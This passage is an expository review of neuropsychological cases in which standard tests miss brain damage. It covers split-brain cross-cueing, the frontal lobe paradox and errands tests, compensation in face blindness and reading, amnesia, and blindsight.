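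Nobody tested BT soon after his operation, so it is unclear whether he ever had a deficit. Some earlier patients with only the splenium left showed selective deficits when researchers tested them within about six months of surgery. This suggests that BT's brain slowly reorganised, as also happens in some people born without a callosum. But one of the earlier patients may have kept a smaller remnant than BT, below some threshold needed for recovery. BT may also have deficits that the bedside tasks cannot detect, since few of them test what the front of the callosum does.

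Scans can also mislead. After complete cuts, some networks for sensation and movement still looked connected, although the same patients failed tasks that required transferring information between the hemispheres. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, scanned eight patients, six with complete cuts, at rest and during 15 minutes of film. The film increased the apparent connectivity between the hemispheres well beyond those networks. Two hemispheres that receive the same sights and sounds can become active together without exchanging anything. For these patients, the crossed touch test was better evidence of the cut than these connectivity measurements.

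### Answering with either hand

Yair Pinto and colleagues directly challenged the classic result in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). They tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. As expected, the patients could not compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field. But they could report pictures anywhere in the field equally well whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. This held even when they were highly confident of having seen the picture. According to an account on OUPblog, earlier researchers had described the effect of the answering hand without measuring it, so nobody knew whether it was absolute or just large.

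Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had split perception but left one conscious person in control of the whole body. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, disagreed and offered three other explanations for the same behaviour. Crude information about location may pass between the hemispheres through deeper parts of the brain that surgeons leave intact. Either hemisphere may be able to steer either hand when the task is only to point. Or one hemisphere may pass information to the other by prompting a small movement, such as a shift of the eyes or a twitch of the face, which an observer might not notice. This is called *cross-cueing*.

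Joe once did something similar openly. According to de Haan and colleagues, researchers flashed a digit to the left of his gaze and trained him to guess it aloud. After each guess, he pointed up or down with his left hand to show whether the next should be higher or lower, until he reached the right digit. De Haan and colleagues add that Joe might have known the digit all along and only had trouble saying it.

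Cueing works best when there are few possible answers. Three yes-or-no cues can single out one of eight digits (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), but singling out one of 1,000 pictures would take ten. Volz and colleagues therefore expect cues to convey a picture's location more easily than its identity, and they say Pinto's results followed exactly this pattern. But Pinto and colleagues report that patients also recognised identity well above chance across the whole visual field, whichever way they answered, so the two groups disagree about the results as well as their interpretation.

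Response times can reveal cueing even when every answer is correct. Patient LB could name digits from 2 to 9 that researchers flashed to the left of his gaze, but he took steadily longer as the digits got larger, as he would if he were counting up to them. He admitted that he counted under his breath until one number "stood out". His case is also hard to interpret because only the last of three scans showed that the cut between his hemispheres was complete.

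Pinto and two colleagues used response times to defend their study in *Cross-cueing cannot explain unified control in split-brain patients* (2017). According to Volz, they argued that their patients were not significantly slower when they answered with the hand controlled by the hemisphere that had not received the picture. Volz and colleagues replied that the patients had had many years to become fast at cueing, and that the original study gave no response times for the experiments with spoken answers. The reply is partly convincing, but it also makes cueing harder to refute, because any speed can then be attributed to practice. Recording eye movements and muscle activity during the task would be a better test.

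Choosing the right test items can also help show whether information has really passed between the hemispheres. When researchers showed the patient JW the word "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, he drew a bow and arrow with his left hand. He could have produced this drawing by combining the two ideas or by drawing each object separately. With "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. The hemispheres seem to have taken turns controlling the same hand, without either one combining the two words.

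Asking patients to compare two pictures on opposite sides of the midline is a stronger test than watching which hand answers, because neither hemisphere has both pictures. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which patients could identify a letter on either side with either hand, but mostly could not say whether two letters on opposite sides matched. This test is still limited, because some patients succeed at such comparisons, and nearly all can judge whether two lines on opposite sides would join up if extended.

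A few experiments avoid the problem by testing for things that split-brain patients do better than healthy people. Volz and colleagues describe one in which patients could remember two different visual sequences, one on each side, and healthy people could not. In another, patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was spread across both sides, but healthy people did not. Neither fatigue nor a general impairment would produce better scores than normal. Pinto and colleagues object that healthy people have also gained from divided displays in some other experiments. This weakens the argument but does not explain why only the patients gained in these two.

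A 2020 review by de Haan and colleagues, with contributors from both sides of the dispute, concluded that the evidence could not settle whether a split brain contains one conscious person or two. In the abstracts for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's March 2026 symposium, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, Edward de Haan repeats the finding that patients can answer with either hand. Michael Miller reports that some of the new German patients did a computerised version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes, and that they showed no sign of unified control.

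Both findings could be correct. The German patients with complete cuts in Bekir's study had lived with them for six months to three years, while Pinto's patients had had many years to find other ways to pass information between the hemispheres. Repeating the eye-tracked task with the German patients ten years after their operations would show whether the split becomes harder to detect with time.

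## Patients with frontal lobe damage who pass standard tests

Some patients with damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead, do well in the clinic, where an examiner tells them what to do, but badly at home and at work. Split-brain patients show the opposite pattern, managing well in ordinary life but failing when an experimenter restricts what they see or how they answer. Neuropsychologists call the frontal pattern the *frontal lobe paradox*, or the *knowing-doing dissociation*, because these patients can often describe a sensible course of action but fail to carry it out. They have trouble with *executive functions*, which include planning, switching between tasks and holding back unsuitable responses.

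### The accountant EVR

The best-known case is EVR, whom Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985. Loring and Meador (2006) retell his history in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*. He was a successful 35-year-old accountant when changes in his personality led doctors to find a large tumour pressing on both frontal lobes. Surgery to remove it left him with damage to the underside and lower inner surface of both lobes.

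EVR went back to work after three months. He then quit to invest in a building partnership with a former co-worker who had lost his job, and EVR lost all his savings. Several later employers dismissed him, mostly for lateness and disorganisation. His marriage ended, as did a second. On some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair, and he could not make a small purchase without weighing brands, prices and the best way to buy.

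None of this showed in his test results. Two years after the operation, he had a verbal IQ of 120, a performance IQ of 108 and a memory score of 140, where the average on each scale is 100. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard test of executive function, a patient must work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. EVR completed all six stages in only 70 cards. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports an IQ of over 130 and high scores on executive tests such as verbal fluency. The two accounts may draw on different test sessions, but both put him above average. One evaluation concluded that his problems were emotional, not neurological, and that psychotherapy could help.

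EVR also gave good answers to questions about social and moral problems. Examiners told him about a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient after learning that the patient had been forced into cannibalism to survive. EVR replied that a psychiatrist's duty was to treat the patient, not to judge him. In his own life, he was trying to persuade a woman he hoped to marry to back a business that would drive wealthy people around the country in a motor home. Eslinger and Damasio concluded that he still knew normal patterns of social behaviour and could recall them when asked, but real situations no longer brought them to mind.

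The amount of missing tissue does not reliably predict such losses. Loring and Meador also describe K.M., a man with severe epilepsy from whom the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the frontal lobes on both sides. As with EVR, tests after the operation showed no impairment. K.M.'s IQ rose from 83 to 94, perhaps partly because he took a different form of the test. He became calmer and more considerate, served in the army until he had another seizure, and seemed to his relatives like his "old self". The removed tissue had been damaged for years and was causing seizures, so taking it out may have had less effect than one would expect from its volume.

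### What the examiner supplies

In a standard test, the examiner sets the goal, explains the rules, and says when to start and stop. Most items take no more than a few minutes, and the patient does one thing at a time. At work, an accountant has to decide what needs doing, in what order, and when to leave one task for another. A patient who can no longer make these decisions may still score normally, because the examiner makes them for him. *Frontal lobe paradox* (2018), an article by two neuropsychologists in The Conversation, makes the same point about hospital wards, where a fixed routine can compensate for a patient's frontal lobe damage.

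Every test gave EVR support that his daily life lacked, so he could pass without needing to recognise a test or hide anything. More tests of the same kind would have given the same reassuring result. Similarly, some language models still answer short questions well after developers remove parts of them, but they fail long tasks.

Question-and-answer tests can miss a patient's difficulty in carrying out instructions. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* (Chau, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews the case of a patient known as Z.P., alongside others with damage at the very front of the frontal lobes. Z.P. memorised two sets of actions, did something else for a while, and then had to perform one set. He could recall both but not which one he was supposed to perform. In another task, he had to respond to an occasional signal while busy with other work. He missed the signal more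 often than healthy people did, although he could repeat the instruction accurately, so an examiner who only asked him for the instruction would have found nothing wrong.

Patients may do worse in daily life than on tests simply because daily life is harder. A mild general decline might then show at work before it shows on tests. High scores do not rule this out, because someone who started far above average can decline considerably and still score in the normal range. A better test would use tasks that are easy individually, so that the only difficulty is organising them.

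### Errands without prompts

Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess designed two tests of this kind, which they reported in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991). In each, the patient has to fit several fairly simple, open-ended tasks into 15 to 30 minutes.

The Six Elements Test consists of six small tasks, which the patient may do in any order. The difficulty is dividing the time among them. If the test lasted 15 minutes, an even split would allow two and a half minutes per task, but the patient would get no signal to move on when that time was up.

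The Multiple Errands Test takes place in a real shopping area. The patient has to buy certain items, find and write down certain facts, and be at a given place at a given time, while following rules such as spending as little money as possible. To do well, the patient has to combine errands sensibly and remember the appointment while busy with something else.

*Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* (Antoniak, Clores and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure for a version set in a department store. The examiner first goes through the errands and the nine rules and answers any questions. The participant then sets off, carrying the lists on a clipboard, a pen, a phone and a ten-dollar bill. The errands include buying a toothbrush, copying a headline from a magazine, returning something to customer service and meeting the examiner ten minutes after the start. The examiner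 follows closely and takes notes but gives no prompts. If the participant asks a question during the test, the examiner replies "I'll leave that up to you" or "Do your best". Afterwards, the examiner asks the participant about any mistakes.

The score is the number of errors, so a higher score is worse. Each errand the participant never attempts counts as one error, as does each broken rule and each errand done only partly or inefficiently, for example by taking too long to choose an item. Someone who forgets the toothbrush, breaks two rules and takes too long to choose a greetings card would score 4.

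Shallice and Burgess tested three patients with head injuries that involved the front of the frontal lobes. All three had IQs above 112 and scored well on tests of perception and language, and two also did well on various other tests of frontal function. Yet all three had severe difficulty with both new tests, typically because they stayed too long on one task. They did significantly worse on the errands than nine healthy people.

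Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients formed intentions normally but could not recall them after a delay without a cue from the situation. This would explain the intact scores, because each question in an ordinary test provides that cue.

### E.L., a patient who went back to work

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman, who survived with a reportedly altered personality. In 2012 a 4 kg steel bar fell from the fifth floor of a building and went through the right front of the skull of E.L., a 24-year-old Brazilian construction worker. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* (de Freitas, Monteiro and colleagues, 2022) describes nine years of follow-up. Scans showed that he had lost about 11% of the volume of his right hemisphere, although the paper's summary gives the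 figure as 11% of his whole brain.

Unlike EVR, E.L. seemed to do well outside the clinic too. He was back on a building site within three months and handled his old workload for about nine months, until he had a seizure, stopped working and began taking an anticonvulsant drug. The researchers found no problems in his family life. He scored normally on tests of intelligence, planning, card sorting and decision-making in a gambling task. But he had deficits in remembering positions in space, on parts of a test of switching attention and in learning lists of words, and his verbal fluency was borderline. De Freitas and colleagues note that the drug can impair thinking and may explain some of these weaknesses.

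E.L. showed a clearer limit on a simple physical task, tapping finger and thumb together. He managed about 41 taps a minute with either hand alone. When he used both hands at once, his rate fell by about 29%, to 29 taps a minute, and the movements of his left hand became uncoordinated. The researchers reported a shortfall of more than 32% compared with healthy people.

Brain scans suggested a reason. When E.L. tapped with his right hand, the activity was mostly in his healthy left hemisphere, which controls that hand. When he tapped with his left hand, both hemispheres became active, possibly because the left was compensating for the damage to the right. When he used both hands, the left hemisphere also had to control his right hand, so it may have had less capacity to compensate.

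The researchers then interfered with the left hemisphere directly using transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disrupts activity in the brain area beneath it. On one day, they stimulated an area involved in working memory and asked E.L. to draw a complicated figure from memory. Before stimulation, he had drawn it as accurately as ten healthy people. On another day, they stimulated an area involved in motivation and rated him for signs such as apathy and flattened emotion.

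| Measure | E.L. after stimulation | Healthy people after stimulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the figure after 3 minutes | fell by about 43% | rose by about 12% |
| Accuracy of the figure after 30 minutes | fell by about 38% | rose by about 14% |
| Rating for apathy and related signs (0 to 125) | rose from 0 to 45 | stayed at 0 |

The healthy group probably improved because they had drawn the figure before. E.L.'s apathy wore off within about an hour. During both kinds of stimulation, slow electrical waves increased over his damaged right hemisphere. These waves are a sign that brain areas are cut off from their usual input. De Freitas and colleagues infer that his left hemisphere normally compensates for the damage by suppressing them.

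The stimulation results show that E.L. depends on his left frontal lobe in a way that healthy people do not, but they don't show that the lobe has taken on a new function. If either frontal lobe is normally enough for drawing the figure, a healthy person can lose the use of the left one for an hour and still draw it, while E.L. has only the left one to rely on. His dependence would then reflect degeneracy that existed before the accident, rather than compensation that developed after it. The scans of his left-hand tapping favour compensation, but they come from one patient. The comparison groups were also small, with four people in the apathy experiment, and the healthy people who received stimulation were not taking E.L.'s drug.

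### A literature that cites itself

EVR became famous because he scored normally on tests despite the problems in his daily life. A collection of such cases can show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. Newstead and colleagues set out to find other evidence for the frontal lobe paradox after British clinicians told them that few people knew of it, although recent articles described it as well known.

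The reviewers screened 20,537 search results, read 52 documents in full and kept 28. Only seven of these were case studies, six from before 2000. None of the seven used the name "frontal lobe paradox" or either of its common alternatives. Of the nine journal articles published since 2000, four were position articles, which argue for a view instead of reporting new data. These tended to cite earlier position articles, sometimes by the same authors, and the citations led back to a handful of case studies published between 1936 and 1986.

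Popular coverage drew on an even narrower range of sources. Three of the four news articles that named the paradox, and a briefing for a House of Commons debate, derived from a single 2018 position article by George and Gilbert. George and Gilbert wrote one of those three news articles themselves, for The Conversation. Under the Mental Capacity Act, which applies in England and Wales, professionals assess whether a person can make a particular decision, and George and Gilbert warned that a patient who talks well may appear not to need support. Newstead and colleagues accept that standard tests miss some deficits after frontal damage, but they object that people are calling for changes to law and practice on so little evidence.

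Second-hand citation has misled this field before. Henry Bigelow, a Harvard surgeon, examined Gage and reported that he had "quite recovered" in body and mind. Loring and Meador note that 11 of the 14 references to Gage in American medical journals before 1868 followed Bigelow's version, and none described a change in behaviour. Gage's doctor, John Harlow, then reported that Gage's employers, who had thought him their best foreman, would not take him back. Accounts of the 1991 study contain a smaller error. Alderman (2003), in *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test*, describes its three patients as unimpaired on other tests of executive function, but the original summary reports this for only two.

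The researchers searched for names of the paradox and related syndromes, so the review could have missed studies that measured the same thing under another name. Its 28 documents do not include Alderman's study, which tested a group of patients. They also omit several cases listed in *The cooking task* (2015), in which patients with frontal damage scored normally on executive tests but struggled with daily activities. There is therefore slightly more evidence than the review suggests, though still not much.

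### What the group studies found

Alderman gave a simplified errands test to 46 healthy people and a mixed group of neurological patients typical of those seen in clinics. The patients did worse even after allowing for differences in IQ, which counts against the idea that the errands test is just a harder test of general ability. Many patients passed the traditional tests of frontal function but failed the errands test, and this pattern was strongly associated with problems that others had observed in their everyday lives. However, "many" does not specify a proportion, and people who attend clinics are more likely than others with similar damage to have noticeable problems.

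Chau and colleagues describe another group study, of 18 patients with damage at the front of the frontal lobes. The patients generally performed normally on a well-structured planning puzzle but planned poorly when arranging a trip for an imaginary couple within limits on cost and time. Both tasks involve planning, so the difference is unlikely to reflect two unrelated abilities, though the trip may have been the harder task.

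There is encouraging evidence that errand tests predict difficulties in daily life. Monash Health's *Validity of the MET* (2024) summarises a 2002 study of a hospital version, in which one type of error strongly predicted everyday difficulties, though one other test predicted them almost as well.

Standard executive tests may also be a weaker measure of frontal lobe function than their reputation suggests. In *Frontal Regions and Executive Function Testing*, Basso, Bosio and colleagues (2025) compared 28 patients with injuries at the front of the brain, at the back, or both, on 25 measures of executive function. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found only one difference between the groups, in how often patients reread a list during a planning task, which they attributed to chance. With about nine patients per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. But if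 frontal patients score much like other patients on these tests, a normal score is weak evidence that the frontal lobes are working normally.

### The price of an open-ended test

In the department-store study, two trained raters followed 14 healthy adults on a shopping trip. Their agreement on most scores was between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but they agreed much less on how often people used strategies such as asking for help. The participants were mostly young and all observed in one shop, so agreement might be lower with patients, whose behaviour varies more.

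Comparing results from different places is harder. Most versions of the errands test depend on a particular shopping centre or hospital, and finding a postbox may be harder in one than in another. The department-store version reduces this problem but does not remove it, because half of the 14 participants had visited the shop before. The test also relies on the situation being new, so a patient's second attempt is not equivalent to the first, which makes it awkward to track recovery. Testing in public takes time, transport and the consent of local businesses, as *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* (2015) points out. Virtual shops are easier to standardise, but Antoniak and colleagues caution that people do not perform in them as they do in real ones.

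An errands test is also better at revealing that something is wrong than at identifying what. Alderman found that memory problems and trouble getting started independently contributed to failure, and that some patients broke rules while others left errands undone. A forgotten toothbrush could therefore reflect a memory problem without frontal damage. Shallice and Burgess could rule this out because they had tested their patients' memory separately. Antoniak and colleagues say the test measures only the effects of executive function on behaviour, not executive function itself.

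In *Navigating the "frontal lobe paradox"*, Elkana (2024) proposes a cheaper approach, in which clinicians watch patients make coffee, plan a dinner party or play a card game whose rules keep changing. Elkana argues that these tasks need no norms because a clinician can see whether the patient succeeded. That may be true of making coffee, but the argument overlooks the mistakes healthy people make on more complicated tasks. In Alderman's study, healthy participants' performance varied with age, and patients differed from them in the kind of errors they made as well as the number. Scoring the unusual errors separately made the test markedly more sensitive, but errors can be identified as unusual only if someone has first recorded the ones healthy people make.

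## Patients who reach the right answer by another route

EVR passed his tests because they did not require the ability he had lost. Other patients pass tests of the ability that their injury damaged, because they reach the answer another way. Someone who cannot recognise faces may match two photographs by the hairline, and someone who can no longer take in a word at a glance may read it letter by letter. An examiner who records only whether answers are right or wrong will notice little of the damage.

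Researchers have exposed such substitutes by removing the information a test is meant to measure, timing the answers, changing the task's format, and asking patients what they were aware of. Each method can also give misleading results.

### A face test that works without the face

*Prosopagnosia*, or face blindness, is a severe difficulty in recognising people by their faces. Some people acquire it through brain damage, while others have a developmental form without any known injury. The Benton Facial Recognition Test, which dates from 1968, was long a standard way to look for it. Murray, Bennetts and colleagues (2021) describe the test in *An Update of the Benton Facial Recognition Test*. In each trial, the person sees a target face above six others and picks out those that show the same individual. The faces stay in view, so nobody has to remember them. The first 6 trials have one match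 each and the other 16 have three, so the maximum score is 54. Guessing would give a score of about 25, with 1 point from the first set and 24 from the second.

In 2003, Duchaine and Weidenfeld reported that most ordinary people still reached a typical score on a face recognition test when the inner features of the faces were hidden, using only the hairline and eyebrows. A year later, Duchaine and Nakayama found that 7 of 11 people with developmental face blindness scored in the typical range on the normal version of the test.

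The results with masked faces prove that people can pass the test without the ability it is named for, but not that any particular patient did so. The volunteers used hairlines only because the experimenters had left them little else. The seven people with face blindness might have done the same, or they might perceive faces well enough and have trouble only with remembering them. Their condition is also developmental, so there is no healthy earlier state to compare with. Their scores show that the test can miss face blindness, but a patient with a known injury is better evidence that it can miss an internal change.

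Some later tests remove misleading cues by using tightly cropped photographs from a single day. Critics object that this makes the task less like real life, where the same face looks different from one day to the next. When Murray and colleagues revised the Benton test, they instead used photographs taken on different days, often months apart, so that hairstyle, skin tone and lighting would be poor guides to identity.

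### Slow but correct

In 2001 a haemorrhage damaged the back of DY's right hemisphere, and he did not recognise his wife or grandchildren when they visited him in hospital. In *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar*, Jansari, Miller and colleagues (2015) report that he scored 41 on the Benton test, just within normal limits. Another research team had taken a normal Benton score in a similar patient as a sign of intact face perception. Jansari and colleagues also timed DY, who took 12 minutes. He tends to talk through such tasks, and they could hear him laboriously comparing features one by one.

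Murray's ordinary volunteers aged 40 to 60 averaged about four minutes on a computerised version. The slowest of 32 people with developmental face blindness took about as long as DY. The comparison is rough, because DY was older than these volunteers and talking takes time, but neither is likely to explain a threefold difference.

DY's mistakes also showed that he relied on individual features. He once identified a photograph of his neuropsychologist as the singer George Michael, apparently because of the goatee, slightly darker skin and gold earring. A more systematic test used upside-down faces. Inversion makes it hard to see how the features fit together, and the accuracy of Murray's younger volunteers on the revised test fell from 79% to 57% when the faces were inverted. DY identified inverted faces as quickly and accurately as healthy people did. His feature-by-feature method is therefore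 probably one that everybody has, but he has to rely on it even for upright faces.

PS acquired face blindness when a bus hit her in London in 1992. She recognises objects normally, and she went back to work as a kindergarten teacher. Fysh and Ramon (2022), in *Accurate but inefficient*, used her as a positive control for four published tests in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person. Researchers use these tests to measure differences in ability between people, but the tests were not designed to diagnose face blindness. PS's accuracy was in the normal range on all four.

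To take account of speed, Fysh and Ramon calculated:

inverse efficiency = average time for a correct answer ÷ share of answers correct

A higher score is worse. If two people both get 80% right, but one takes 4 seconds per pair and the other 12, they score 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 and 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15.

| Test | Pairs of faces | Healthy people tested | How many were slower than PS | p-value for PS's efficiency against people her age |
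| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kent Face Matching Test | 40 | 65 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Person Identification Challenge Test | 40 | 181 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Expertise in Facial Comparison Test | 84 | 181 | 2 | 0.129 |
| Glasgow Face Matching Test | 40 | 65 | 3 | 0.166 |

Only the Kent test detected PS's deficit by this measure, which Fysh and Ramon attribute to its more difficult pairs. But the comparison group for each test was just five or six people of about her age, and even a large difference can fail to reach significance in groups that small. Her result on the second test narrowly missed the significance threshold, which was about 0.017 after correction for multiple comparisons. She did significantly worse than the much larger groups of younger people on all four tests.

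But healthy people also slow down with age, so the younger groups are not a fair standard. In Murray's study, volunteers aged 40 to 60 were about as accurate on the computerised Benton test as those aged 18 to 30, but took nearly 50% longer. A tester who measures speed therefore needs a fairly large comparison group of the right age, while one who counts only errors might not.

Measuring response time doesn't detect everyone either. Murray and colleagues gave both the old and the revised Benton test to the 32 people with developmental face blindness. Seventeen were unusually slow or inaccurate on at least one version. Nine of the 17 were only slow, so accuracy alone would have missed them. The other 15 passed both versions on both measures. Murray and colleagues regard their face perception as intact, which would place the problem elsewhere, perhaps in memory. But a quick and effective substitute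 for normal face perception would produce the same results. Looser cut-offs would identify more people, but the study's cut-offs already flagged about one in eight ordinary volunteers on each version.

### Reading without the usual pathway

*Reading without the left ventral occipito-temporal cortex* (Seghier, Neufeld and colleagues, 2012) describes how a patient, AH, read at age 49, almost four years after a clot in a vein led to a brain haemorrhage. The haemorrhage damaged 41 cubic centimetres of her left hemisphere, about the volume of a golf ball. The damage included the left ventral occipito-temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that researchers think skilled readers need to take in all the letters of a word at once.

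AH read 154 of 160 words (96%) correctly. The words had three to nine letters, and each extra letter added about 280 milliseconds to her response time. She read a three-letter word in about a second, and a nine-letter word would take about 1.7 seconds longer. This pattern is expected if someone identifies letters one after another. However, the added time per letter was moderate for a patient with this kind of damage, and Seghier and colleagues infer from her speed on short words that she could still process some letters together.

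The delay caused errors when time was limited. On another list, each word stayed on the screen for three seconds. AH read 96% of the shorter words with regular spellings, but only 72% of the longer ones. For words with irregular spellings, such as "debt" or "cough", the figures were 82% and 60%. Nearly all her errors were failures to answer.

A deadline also revealed a problem that didn't involve letters. AH named 70 of 76 pictures with no time limit. In the scanner, where three pictures appeared together every 4.5 seconds, she named 48%. The pictures were different, and she had to whisper her answers lying down, so time pressure may not explain the whole drop. She read 72% of short, common words at the same pace, but people generally take longer to name a picture than to read its name. Her scores under the deadline would be easier to interpret alongside the healthy volunteers' scores on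 the same items.

The scans showed more directly how she read. Seghier and colleagues analysed them with dynamic causal modelling, a statistical method for comparing models of how activity in one brain area drives activity in another. They compared 124 possible sets of connections among five areas of the left hemisphere. The best model had a probability of 0.52, more than all the others together. In this model, signals travelled from the visual cortex through two regions of the temporal lobe to the areas that control speech. One of these regions was the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the lobe. Adding connections to the destroyed area made the models worse, as expected if that area no longer contributed.

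Seghier and colleagues then looked for the same pathway in 29 skilled readers and found it in use alongside the usual one. People whose usual pathway responded less to reading and naming tended to use the other one more (correlations of −0.47 to −0.59). One 24-year-old woman had a very weak connection into the usual reading area and still performed at ceiling. AH's injury therefore seems to have made her depend on a pathway that healthy people already use to varying degrees, which is a case of degeneracy.

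The evidence for the pathway is incomplete. The method can only compare the models researchers give it, and nobody disrupted the pathway to test whether AH would lose the ability to read. All 29 skilled readers showed activity in every region of interest, so their data can't show how common the pathway is in people who lack activity in one of those regions.

The scans also cover only the words AH read best. Seghier and colleagues chose short, common words and a fast pace to give her little opportunity to read letter by letter. They had also tried longer words and invented ones, but she made so many mistakes that they could not interpret her brain activity. The superior temporal pathway may explain how she read "ship", but she may have used other areas to read a nine-letter word slowly.

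### The same objects in a different format

Encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, had left two patients, E.P. and G.P., with permanent amnesia by damaging their medial temporal lobes, the same region as in HM. *Humans learn without explicit thought* (Hopkin, 2005) describes how Larry Squire's team at the University of California, San Diego, gave them a task that researchers normally use with monkeys. In each of eight pairs of objects, the same object was always the correct choice. Healthy people learn this almost at once by remembering which objects were correct. The patients needed many weeks, and at the start of each session they remembered neither the objects nor the task. Even so, they reached 85% and 92.5% correct, where guessing would give 50%, and one of them asked, "How am I doing this?"

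An examiner who saw only the last sessions might have concluded that the patients' memory for the objects was nearly normal. But when the researchers put all the objects out together and asked the patients to sort them into correct and incorrect ones, they could not do it. Someone who remembers that an object was correct can use that fact whether the objects appear in pairs or all together, but the patients seem to have acquired a habit that only the familiar pair could trigger. Squire's team took this as evidence that people, like monkeys, can learn by trial and error without the conscious memory that depends on the medial temporal lobes.

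This probe's weakness is that changing the format also changes the task. Sorting 16 objects involves more choices than picking one of two, and a patient with severe amnesia could forget the instructions halfway through. Retesting the patient on the pairs straight after a failed sort helps to separate these explanations for the failure, because someone who had become tired or confused should also do badly on the pairs.

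Others have proposed that amnesia changes the learning rate of a single system and does not spare a separate system for habits. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* describes a version in which patients learn slowly on every task, so they could build up a skill over many trials but not store an event that happened only once. This would explain why the patients took weeks to learn the pairs. It does not explain why they could not use what they had learned for sorting, unless the system also stores each pair as a unit.

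Changing a task's format to make it easier can also expose an impairment. Fysh and Ramon gave PS 40 photographs to sort by person, without saying how many people were in them. Healthy people find this hard and usually make too many piles, so PS did not stand out. When told there were only two people, healthy people improved, but PS hardly did, because she kept mixing the two faces in each pile. The hint helps only someone who can tell which person a photograph shows.

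A harder test would not have worked as well, because when healthy people score badly, a patient has little room to do worse. PS got 2 out of 10 on a test of matching young faces to photographs taken 25 years later, and this counted as normal because healthy people averaged only 3.7.

### Choosing correctly and reporting nothing

Damage to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, makes people blind in part of their visual field. They say they see nothing there and fail the standard clinical test, in which they press a button whenever a light appears. In 1973 Pöppel, Held and Frost first showed that such patients could still locate lights there by guessing (*A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*).

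Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues followed this up in 1974 with a patient, DB, who had no sight on his left side after damage to the right visual cortex. They flashed a light on that side and asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched its position only weakly, but when he reached for it with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes these experiments, which gave rise to the term *blindsight*.

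Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, describes a later design that collects a choice and a report on every trial. The patient GY had lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere in a road accident at age eight. He watched for a moving spot on his blind side and pressed one of two keys to indicate its direction, guessing if necessary. He used another two keys to indicate whether he had had any experience of the spot, however slight. As the experimenters lowered the spot's contrast, he reported an experience much less often but still judged its direction well. If they had recorded only the direction keys, they would have had little reason to think anything was wrong with his sight.

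Even animals can give this kind of report. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig trained monkeys that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side to press a separate panel when no light appeared. The monkeys could locate lights on the blind side very well, but in this task they pressed the "no light" panel when a light appeared there.

Weiskrantz wrote that only a minority of patients with this kind of damage had shown blindsight. In *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients*, all 12 patients scored between 44% and 55% on four forced-choice tasks, about what guessing would produce. But results can depend heavily on the stimulus. GY performed at chance when detecting a patch of light that appeared gradually, but almost perfectly when it appeared only slightly more abruptly.

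### Stray light, spared cortex and cautious answers

One of several ordinary explanations critics offered for blindsight was that light from the stimulus scatters inside the eye and reaches the part of the retina that still supports normal vision. Weiskrantz's answer relies on the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no light receptors. Patients could not detect a light that fell exactly on that spot, but they could detect the same light when it fell in the blind area around it. If they had been detecting scattered light, they would have detected it in both places.

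Small islands of visual cortex might also have survived the damage. Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues found a patient whose blindsight was limited to a tiny patch of the blind area and whose scan showed a little remaining visual cortex. This explanation is less plausible for GY, who could trace the path of a moving target with his hand throughout his blind side. That would have required many islands, but his scans showed only a remnant that serves central vision. As Phillips (2021) points out in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, nobody can rule out surviving islands in DB, because metal clips in his brain prevented careful mapping of the damage.

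Phillips himself objects that blindsight patients do see something, but so faintly and strangely that they decline to call it seeing. Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence, shows how this could produce the results. Suppose an internal signal averages 0 when nothing is there and 2 when there is a light, and varies around each average with a standard deviation of 1. A cautious patient who answers "yes" only when the signal is above 4 will report about 2% of the lights. But with the same visual signal, a patient who has to say which of two intervals contained the light can pick the one with the stronger signal and be right 92% of the time.

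A more sensitive scale might reveal experience that a yes-or-no question misses. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested GR, a 31-year-old woman who was blind in the upper right of her visual field. She had to identify a triangle, circle or square. When she answered only yes or no to whether she had seen the shape, her answers had no significant link to her accuracy on her blind side. The researchers then gave her four options: "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". With this scale, the clearer she said the shape was on her blind side, the more often she identified it correctly, as on her good side.

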